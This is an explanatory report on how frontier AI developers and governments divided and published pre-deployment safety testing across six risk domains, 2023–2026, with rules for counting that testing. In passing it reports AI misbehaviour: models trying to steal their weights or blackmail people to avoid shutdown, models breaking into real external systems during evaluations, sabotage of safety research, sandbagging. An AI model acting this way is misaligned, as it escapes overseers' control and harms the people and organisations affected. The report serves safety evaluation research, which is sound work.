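# How Pre-Deployment Testing of Frontier AI Models Was Divided Among Risk Domains, 2023–2026

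## What is tested before a frontier model is released, and where it is reported

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test each model before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into computer networks. They also test for bad tendencies in the model, such as deceiving its users. Some governments run their own tests. Developers then publish part of their results alongside the model, usually in a system card (some developers say "model card"), which also describes the tests and safeguards.

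Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, traces the system card to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short document setting out a model's intended uses, evaluation data and ethical considerations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, helped establish the longer version now usual for frontier models. It described the model's risks, the work of outside experts and OpenAI's safety measures, some of which OpenAI admitted were brittle. For practical purposes, the published record of frontier testing starts with that card. Formal thresholds came later, with the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is a safety framework, which is a standing policy that names the severe risks a developer tests for and the results that trigger stronger safeguards.

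Testing effort is limited, and developers choose how to divide it. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biology. Such choices raise the questions of how developers and governments divided their published testing among the main risks, how that division changed between model generations, and how much of the change is only reclassification, where a developer moves an unchanged test to a different heading.

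In May 2025, Anthropic's system card reported cyber tests within the chapter on the company's safety framework. By September 2026, they had their own chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That move alone doesn't show how much testing took place, but the tests had also changed. The 2025 card relied on puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, while the 2026 card has a new set, including ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz.

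### The six risk domains

Biological risk is the help a model could give to someone trying to obtain, make or release a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Developers can measure it with an uplift trial, which compares people working with the model to people working without it. To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, though every participant still made critical errors. The groups were small and the margins were wide (13 percentage points either way). Anthropic also considers a written plan a weak proxy for a real attack, which would require materials, persistence and laboratory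 skill as well.

Chemical risk is the same concern applied to chemical weapons. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that seek help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of success against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers often group chemical risk with biological, radiological and nuclear risks as CBRN. Radiological and nuclear risks are not among the six domains.

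Cyber risk covers finding and exploiting software flaws and attacking networks. A typical test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

Autonomy is the ability to carry out long, difficult tasks without supervision, especially AI research. One of Anthropic's tests was a suite of AI research tasks on which a score below 0.6 ruled out the level of ability that worried the company. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, while its generally weaker predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that the gap was partly due to its having tuned the prompts for the older model. Such results depend a good deal on how much effort testers put into getting a model to show its abilities.

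Persuasion covers a model's ability to manipulate people or shift their beliefs, including through covert campaigns. Anthropic currently tests how well a model can plan and run a simulated influence operation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models) and its targets were simulated people.

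Misalignment propensity is a model's tendency to act against the wishes of its developer or users. Testers put Claude Opus 4 in extreme situations and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It sometimes tried to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, or to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic found such behaviour rare and hard to elicit in the final model, but more common than in earlier models.

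These domains overlap. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, lists persuasion, cyberattacks and AI research among the abilities a model could use to undermine human control. A hacking test can therefore provide evidence about both the risk that criminals will misuse a model and the risk that the model will escape human oversight.

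### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

Developers run three kinds of test within a domain, and cyber has examples of all three. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. A propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do unprompted. Song and colleagues argue that risk assessment needs both, because an ability causes harm only if it is used. A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop people from misusing the model's abilities.

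To measure capability, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools, with up to 30 attempts at each challenge. The model solved 12 of 15 web application challenges, including all 11 easy ones, but neither of the 2 hard ones. It also solved 2 of 4 network challenges, which require moving through several connected machines. Anthropic watched for refusals during these runs, because a model that declines a task looks weaker than it is. For the same reason, developers usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards for such tests.

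Propensity concerns what a model attacks without being asked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during capability evaluations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. Scores from such runs are evidence about cyber capability, while the model's conduct is evidence about misalignment propensity. In Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, a section on "out-of-scope cyberoffense" is likewise in the alignment chapter, not the cyber chapter.

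To test the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sent the model 150 malicious coding requests that its usage policy clearly prohibited. It also sent two sets of 50 borderline requests, some harmful and some not, to check that the model was not refusing everything. Without safeguards, the model had an average safety score of 88%. Anthropic's protections, which included harmlessness training and measures to detect and steer malicious use after release, raised the score to close to 100%. By September 2026, safeguard tests had their own sections in the cyber chapter, next to the capability tests, so counting the whole chapter as capability testing overstates how much was done.

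Developers do not always use these terms this way. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how the model responds to users' dangerous requests. When counting tests, it is cleaner to reserve "propensity" for unprompted behaviour and to class tests of responses to malicious requests as safeguard tests.

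### From test to publication

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a well-documented example of the process from testing to reporting. Anthropic tested a series of snapshots, copies saved at different points in training, rather than a single finished model. Some had gone through safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions without it, which let testers see abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Anthropic generally ran every evaluation on every snapshot, with and without the mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Some snapshots did better on CBRN tests and others on cyber or autonomy, so as a precaution the company included the scores of all of them in its internal report.

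Anthropic then compared the results with capability thresholds. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, a model needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Most of the tests were rule-out evaluations, in which a low enough score shows that the model falls short of the threshold. A smaller number were rule-in evaluations, which are harder and more expensive but can show that a model has crossed it. On a set of virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled the ability out, a score above 80% suggested that the model needed ASL-3 protections, and a score in between meant that more evidence was needed. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

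The uplift trial was less clear. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which was within the acceptable range but close enough to the limit that the company would not rule out the danger. The Frontier Red Team wrote up the findings, and a second team criticised them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided to release Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70 times, under the lower standard.

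For cyber, by contrast, the policy set no formal threshold at any level, so Anthropic ran dozens of challenges and judged overall that the model's abilities were not catastrophically risky. The number of tests in a domain is therefore a poor measure of how much that domain influenced the decision.

The card reports only part of the testing. It mainly gives results for the final model, although the decision drew on every snapshot. Anthropic withheld some CBRN thresholds and results as too sensitive. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but the card includes none of those results. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4 jointly before release, but the card names only the areas they covered, which were CBRN, cyber and autonomy. A domain that gets little space in a card may therefore have been tested extensively.

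A long section also does not show that the testing was adequate. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety, and that this problem is worst for biological and cyber risks. Opus 4's uplift trial does better because it has stated cut-offs, but the same criticism could be made of much of the cyber section.

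### Who publishes what

Developers do not all use the same kind of document. The table draws mainly on Samadi, who compared eight release documents from four developers.

| Document | Scope | Publisher | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One release, sometimes two related models | OpenAI, Anthropic | GPT-4 (2023), Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) |
| Model card with a separate framework report | One model, with the severe-risk tests in the second document | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro |
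| Combined safety and preparedness report | One model, before and after safeguards | Meta | Muse Spark |
| Periodic risk report | Several models at once | Anthropic | February and August 2026 |
| Government test report | One model, selected risks | US and UK institutes | OpenAI's o1 |

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is short and states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels. The framework report defines those levels and gives the case for release, so a comparison based on the card alone would miss most of the relevant material. Meta's report on Muse Spark separates what the model could do before safeguards from the risk that remained afterwards. Before safeguards, its chemical and biological abilities probably reached the high-risk category. OpenAI's cards are similar to Anthropic's but shorter. Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT 5.5* describes one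 of them as stingy with detail compared with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes.

Risk reports are published on a schedule rather than with each model release, and their headings can mislead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February lists sabotage by AI models as its first "autonomy threat model". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses the heading "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in the same place. Both chapters deal largely with misalignment propensity, despite the word "autonomy" in the February heading.

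They also show what happens when models saturate the tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of the February report by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. The company's conclusion about automated research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, even though a survey takes up little space in a report.

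Outside evaluators' findings have mostly been published in the developers' own documents, but that has begun to change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Governments publish separately but less regularly, and their testing can stop for reasons unrelated to any release. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents under test took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had tightened its controls and could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

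## Choosing a measure of testing effort

No developer appears to publish a testing budget by risk domain. The table of contents in Anthropic's 245-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has no entry for staff time or spending. Anyone comparing the testing effort in biology and cyber therefore has to infer it from what developers do publish. Five imperfect measures are available.

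| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How often cards disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | How much the developer chose to explain | The cost of the tests, and anything published elsewhere | Always, though some cards are web pages without page numbers |
| Distinct evaluations | The breadth of testing | The size of each test and the work put into it | Usually, if the developer reports such tests at all |
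| Human time | Trials and expert probing, which are slow and expensive | Automated testing | Often for trial participants, seldom for experts or staff |
| Outside testers | Scrutiny from beyond the company | How much access the testers had and how much work they did | Names often, hours seldom |
| Computing used | Repeated runs and long agent tasks | Human work | Limits for a few single tests, but no totals by domain |

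### What the measures pick up

Pages are the easiest unit to count, even for a document published as a web page. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, used a browser's print format to measure Meta's model card for Llama 4 at 14.5 pages. But length also depends on the size of the charts and how much the developer explains.

Counting distinct evaluations measures testing more directly, but the result depends on what counts as one evaluation. The institute's July 2025 table lists seven evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with 100 tasks in total. They are five sets of capture-the-flag challenges, a set of three simulated networks, and Cybench, which has 39 challenges. The table lists two evaluations for OpenAI's o3, with 102 tasks in total. They are a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges and a test with two simulated networks. Anthropic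 therefore did more than three times as much cyber testing as OpenAI if we count evaluations, but slightly less if we count tasks.

The number of evaluations can also fall while effort holds steady or rises. The same table lists ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while the Mythos Preview card lists seven for chemical and biological weapons together. Anthropic left out the tests that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had saturated, one that expert red teaming (experts probing the model for dangerous help) had superseded, and another because of concerns about its task specifications and scoring. The company says these tests had played only a very limited role in its earlier assessments.

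A count of evaluations also does not measure how hard the testers worked to draw out a model's abilities. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, but both results count as one evaluation.

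Outside testers are hard to compare because the same organisation can do very different amounts of work from one assessment to another. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, using API access and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic used much more internal information, but a count of testers would record one organisation in each case. The later report calls the snapshot that METR had tested "Model 3 Early", so a careless count could treat one model as two.

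Some organisations write tests without running them. For example, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped Anthropic develop the two long virology tasks in the Mythos Preview card. It makes sense to count an organisation as an outside tester only if it ran or graded tests of the model.

The amount of computing used would be a good measure of automated testing if developers disclosed it. Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score for each test, so one score in the card can represent many runs. Developers sometimes give the limits for a single test, such as a number of hours or tokens (the units of text that a model processes). But ranking domains by computing would favour those that developers test with long agent runs over those that they test with people.

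### Seven pages on the ability that stopped a release

Mythos Preview is an example of how badly page counts can mislead. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because of these abilities. It instead offered access to partners that maintain important software, only for cybersecurity work.

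Yet the card's cyber chapter takes up only seven pages (47 to 53), or 3% of the whole. The chemical and biological section has 13 pages, although the risk there was effectively similar to that of earlier models, and the alignment assessment has 91. Ranking the domains by page count would make cyber look like a minor concern.

Counting evaluations doesn't fix the problem. The chapter reports three tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (Cybench, CyberGym and Firefox 147) and some external testing, while the chemical and biological section reports seven evaluations. Anthropic had put the details of its cyber findings, which are missing from the chapter, in a technical blog post that accompanied the release.

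A fair count therefore has to include companion documents for every domain. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out on the same day as the card and has its own sections on training monitoring and on abilities such as secret keeping. Adding the blog post without the risk update would correct the figure for cyber but leave the one for misalignment too low. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, compiled all the public evidence on the model's cyber abilities. That is a better basis for judging one domain, but repeating it for six domains and dozens of models would take a great deal of work.

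Anthropic's reporting policy can also lead to shorter sections as models become more dangerous. Anthropic says that if a model has passed a threshold and the necessary protections are already in place, the company may give less detail on whether the model passed, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. A shorter section may therefore mean that the developer accepts that the model has passed the threshold.

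### An uplift trial and a benchmark of equal length

Two biology tests in the Mythos Preview card take up about two pages each. One is an uplift trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Each had 16 hours, so the trial took up to 448 hours of participants' time, not including grading.

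The graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8, so Mythos Preview helped but fell well short of it.

The other test is an automated benchmark from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. The model receives a small set of measurements, predicts how well other RNA sequences will work and designs new ones. Mythos Preview had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a million tokens, so the test used at most 16 hours of tool time. On average, it beat three quarters of the 57 human participants at both prediction and design, though not the best of them. The participants came from a pool that Dyno had been testing since 2018, so not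 all of the human work behind the benchmark was done for this card.

The two tests take up the same number of pages, and each counts as one evaluation. Only a measure of human time distinguishes them, and the difference can be large. A further trial, in which ten biologists had up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, is described in less than one page.

The exercises for Mythos 5.2 were of a similar size. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's results for two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Each had 16 participants and a 16-hour time limit. If all 32 were different people and used all their time, the two exercises took 512 hours of participants' time. In the first scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second.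 Even so, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The card also reports that graders estimated it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. These are estimates of the labour the model saved, which is a test result, so the increase does not show whether Anthropic put more effort into testing.

Human time has other traps:

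- Cards rarely give hours for experts. More than a dozen took part in the red teaming of Mythos Preview, and two specialists in chemical weapons synthesis covered chemical risk, but Anthropic doesn't say how long they spent.
- Elapsed time is not labour. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview. That could have occupied three people or fifty.
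- Developers reuse old results. The virology trial appears alongside an earlier one for Opus 4.5, with 10 assisted participants and 11 controls. Someone adding up hours across cards should count that trial once.

Agents may also make human time less useful as a measure. Anthropic had Mythos Preview attempt the virology protocol five times as an agent, without a human participant. Those runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the average for people working with the model. If developers replace some participants with agents, human hours will fall even if the evidence is just as good.

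### Rules for counting

Under the page rule, a section runs from its first page to the page before the next heading. The Future of Life Institute's figures for Opus 4 show why a fixed rule helps. Its table puts biology on pages 88 to 103 and AI research on pages 101 to 113, so it counts three pages twice. It also leaves pages 87, 114 and 115 out of every domain. These two errors cancel, so the domain figures add up to the correct total of 36 pages, but the division among domains is wrong.

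The rule works for chapters and main sections but is unreliable for short subsections. In the Mythos Preview card, the scenario trial with ten biologists and the subsection after it both start on page 29, so the rule counts the trial as zero pages. Where a finer division is necessary, it is better to estimate fractions of a page and label them as estimates.

A page share is hard to interpret without its denominator. By the institute's page ranges, the cyber sections for Opus 4 and o3 each have seven pages under this rule. That is 6% of Anthropic's 122-page card and 22% of OpenAI's 31.5-page card. The choice of denominator matters just as much within a single card. The cyber chapter for Mythos Preview is 3% of the whole document, 6% of the pages on chemical and biological risk, autonomy, cyber and alignment, and 21% of those pages if alignment is left out. All three figures are correct, so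 someone could choose among them to make cyber testing look neglected or generous.

Page counts and evaluation counts should appear side by side, because long explanations tend to inflate the page count and many small tests tend to inflate the evaluation count. A distinct evaluation here means a named test with its own tasks and its own reported result. A separate column could show that Anthropic's seven cyber evaluations of Opus 4 and OpenAI's two of o3 had about the same number of tasks in total. Companion documents should also have their own column, so that readers can see the system card's figures with and without them.

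Every count should also name the version of the card, since developers revise cards after release. Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 25 June, changing the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the report. It also corrected its account of one benchmark, which had included a grading change that did not yet apply to the published scores. Such edits can change how a test is described, though they seldom change the page count.

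Finally, two people should do the coding independently and report where they disagree. The institute's table gives the alignment section of the Opus 4 card as 30 pages in one place (pages 19 to 48) and 29 in another (pages 22 to 51). Both ranges contain 30 pages. The second total seems to come from subtracting the first page number from the last. The start and end pages both differ by three, which suggests that the two entries use different page numbering. A second coder would probably have caught both problems.

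Raw agreement between coders can look better than it is when one domain dominates. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Mythos Preview card has 125 pages on chemical and biological risk, autonomy, cyber and alignment, 91 of them on alignment. Two coders who assigned pages at random in the card's own proportions would agree on 56% of them, mostly because both would choose alignment. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it would be about 0.77 for coders who agreed on 90% of pages. The disagreements are also worth publishing, since they tend to involve tests that could reasonably go under either of two domains.

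### What existing comparisons measured

The Future of Life Institute's tables come closest to a count by domain. The July 2025 table covers seven developers and gives the named tests, the level of detail, page ranges and the length of each card. It also counts the pages on external evaluations: five for o3, two for Opus 4 and half a page for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The November 2025 table covers eight developers and gives more detail on methods, such as whether a developer tested the version it released, but it omits the page totals, so readers have to calculate each domain's share from the page ranges.

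Those ranges show how scattered the evidence can be. The cyber tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are on pages 32 to 45 and page 148, and the material on misalignment for GPT-5 is in three places, so counting only the chapter with the obvious title would miss part of each. Both tables also combine biology with chemistry. Neither has a row for persuasion, and the November table lists xAI's persuasion test under scheming and misalignment.

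The tables also show how many developers report tests at all. In July, three of the seven developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) named their biological or chemical tests. Meta said it had done such testing but gave no details. By November, xAI had also named its tests, making the total four of eight.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses transparency and whether outsiders can verify the results, not how much testing took place. Several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results depend on internal methods, large computing budgets or settings that outsiders cannot use. A developer could therefore put a lot of effort into a test and still score badly on Simula's criteria.

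Simula also argues that Anthropic reported one finding in the card quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Counting pages or tests would not reveal that kind of problem.

The newest comparison, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), measures length in words. It covers about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. Unlike page counts, word counts don't depend on layout and work equally well for web pages, but they ignore charts and are slower to do by hand.

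The resulting card set, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine developers and gives word counts, such as 28,000 for GPT-6 Astra's card. It was made to help readers compare models, so it counts the words in whole documents, not the words on each risk. Campsie and colleagues also explain that results on the same benchmark may not come from the same test, because developers use different subsets of the tasks, different scaffolds and different amounts of reasoning. Two developers that both report Cybench results may therefore have put quite different amounts of work into the testing.

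### Unpublished and classified tests

None of the five measures can capture testing that leaves no public trace. Some of this testing is classified or too sensitive to publish, like the nuclear and radiological results missing from the Opus 4 card. Some is done by outside groups. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several such groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber, loss-of-control, CBRN and harmful manipulation risks. It used the results in its risk assessment but described the work only in general terms, without giving the number of groups or the hours they spent.

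These gaps are probably uneven across domains. Developers have stronger reasons to withhold a pathogen protocol than a test of whether a model flatters its users, so published counts probably understate biological and chemical testing compared with misalignment testing. The size of that bias is unknown and could vary from card to card.

A count can distinguish between tests reported as not run and tests that are simply not mentioned. For developers with no published biological or chemical tests, the Future of Life Institute's July table uses "None", while its November table uses "Not Mentioned", which is more accurate. Of the cases here, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 justifies entering a zero, because the institute records that Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of it, internal or external.

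## Assigning changing categories to the same six domains

Anyone counting pages or tests has to decide which of the six domains each one belongs to. Headings are an unreliable guide because developers change them. Since 2023, OpenAI has put the ability to do AI research under "model autonomy", "AI self-improvement" and "loss of control". Developers occasionally say when only the name has changed. OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and called this "a naming change, not a change in the underlying evaluation". More often, readers have to work out whether only the name has changed from the safety frameworks, which supply most of the headings for severe risks.

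Biological, chemical and cyber tests are fairly easy to follow from one framework to the next. Most of the difficulty comes from the headings "autonomy" and "loss of control", because either can cover both a model's ability to work alone and its tendency to act against its developer's wishes. This report treats those as separate domains.

### OpenAI's categories in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, on 18 December 2023. It tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI said it grouped some risks together to operate efficiently and keep the list short. Tests of deception and social engineering came under persuasion. AI research came under model autonomy, along with autonomous replication and adaptation (a model copying itself, keeping itself running and adjusting to obstacles).

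The model autonomy heading covered a wide range of abilities. A model reached "medium" if it could complete well-specified coding tasks, or carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server. "High" required open-ended machine learning work on a production codebase. "Critical" meant the model could survive and replicate in the wild, steal its own weights or do AI research without human help. Because these are all abilities, the whole heading goes into the autonomy domain. A test of whether a model can con someone when told to counts as a persuasion test, but a test of whether it deceives its own users unprompted belongs under misalignment propensity.

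OpenAI replaced this list on 15 April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
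- The outcome is new, in that nobody could achieve it with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI listed five more as research categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests.

| December 2023 | April 2025 | Domain |
|---|---|---|
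| Cybersecurity | Tracked: cybersecurity | Cyber |
| CBRN | Tracked: biological and chemical | Biological or chemical |
| CBRN | Research: nuclear and radiological | None of the six |
| Model autonomy | Tracked: AI self-improvement | Autonomy |
| Model autonomy | Research: long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation | Autonomy |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Persuasion |
| Deception, as part of persuasion | Research: undermining safeguards, which includes deception | Misalignment propensity |
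| No equivalent | Research: sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) | Misalignment propensity |

OpenAI separated self-improvement from the rest of model autonomy because it considered a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI research a distinct danger that needs its own tests. It judged the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature for tracking. It said that nuclear weapons work depends on classified information, so it could not study the area fully outside a classified setting. It also said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation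 as a critical risk, while the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed with the removal.

Splitting model autonomy into three parts doesn't change a count by domain, because all three stay in the autonomy domain. It could affect what OpenAI publishes, though. The company committed to publishing capability evaluations for each tracked category in major releases, but for research categories it committed only to sharing summaries "where feasible." Because replication is a research category and cyber is a tracked one, a card without a replication test is weaker evidence that nobody ran one than a card without a cyber test would be.

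The combined heading "biological and chemical" can also mislead. OpenAI said it would prioritise biological evaluations, because biological threats are potentially more severe, and use the results as indicators for the whole category. Sections under this heading should therefore count as biological by default. Only a named chemical test, or a passage specifically on chemical risk, should go into the chemical domain.

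The 2023 framework had only one sentence on misalignment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version covers safeguards against a misaligned model at length, but cyber is the only tracked category that clearly triggers them. Someone doing the count may therefore find material on misalignment in passages about cyber safeguards.

### OpenAI's second framework and the unfinished rewrite

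On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. The new framework has four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

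The same OpenAI test can therefore fall under two official headings. A test of AI research ability is evidence about "AI self-improvement" under the Preparedness Framework and about "loss of control" under the newer document. Persuasion is outside the Preparedness Framework but appears in the newer document as harmful manipulation, though this does not mean OpenAI has resumed testing for it. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluations before release. It has set risk tiers for the other three categories but not for manipulation.

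Less than three months later, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework as well. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was already under way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI wrote only that it "will evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment, and it gave no new list of categories. OpenAI had overhauled the existing categories in April 2025, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described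 most of the framework as dating from December 2023.

OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, which may or may not be the replacement. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has the three tracked categories from April 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results under those headings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reached Critical for cyber and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

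In this count, the April 2025 categories therefore apply to OpenAI's cards up to at least GPT-6.2. The delay in updating the framework is still awkward for OpenAI, which had expected in the April 2025 version to update it before any of its models reached a Critical level. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had reached that level for cyber, apparently with the update still unfinished.

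The next version of OpenAI's framework may rely less on risk domains. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, organises the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal use and external release. If the new framework and later cards are organised the same way, their headings will be little help in assigning tests to the six domains, and anyone counting the tests will have to classify them one by one.

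### How Anthropic came to use "autonomy" for two things

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required ASL-3 protections for a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Biological and cyber abilities came under misuse. Autonomy mainly meant autonomous replication, which Anthropic planned to measure with tasks a model would need to complete to survive and spread without human help.

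Version 2, from October 2024, set separate capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research and development. Anthropic replaced the threshold for replication with a checkpoint based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing but would not by itself trigger stronger protections. Anthropic listed cyber operations among the capabilities it would investigate without a formal threshold. It also mentioned persuasion, but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

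Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a higher CBRN threshold and split the AI research threshold into two levels. Both changes added thresholds without adding domains, so an increase in thresholds does not show that a developer is testing for more kinds of risk.

Version 3 followed in February 2026 and introduced the periodic risk reports. The first threat model in these reports is largely about misalignment, although the February report labels it "autonomy". Automated research and development is a separate threat model. Anthropic's use of "autonomy" thus includes both a model's ability to do AI research and the danger that a model will misuse its freedom to act. The two are connected, because a misaligned model can do more damage if it can work alone for long periods, but testing a model's research ability requires capability evaluations, while testing whether it will misuse its freedom requires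 propensity evaluations.

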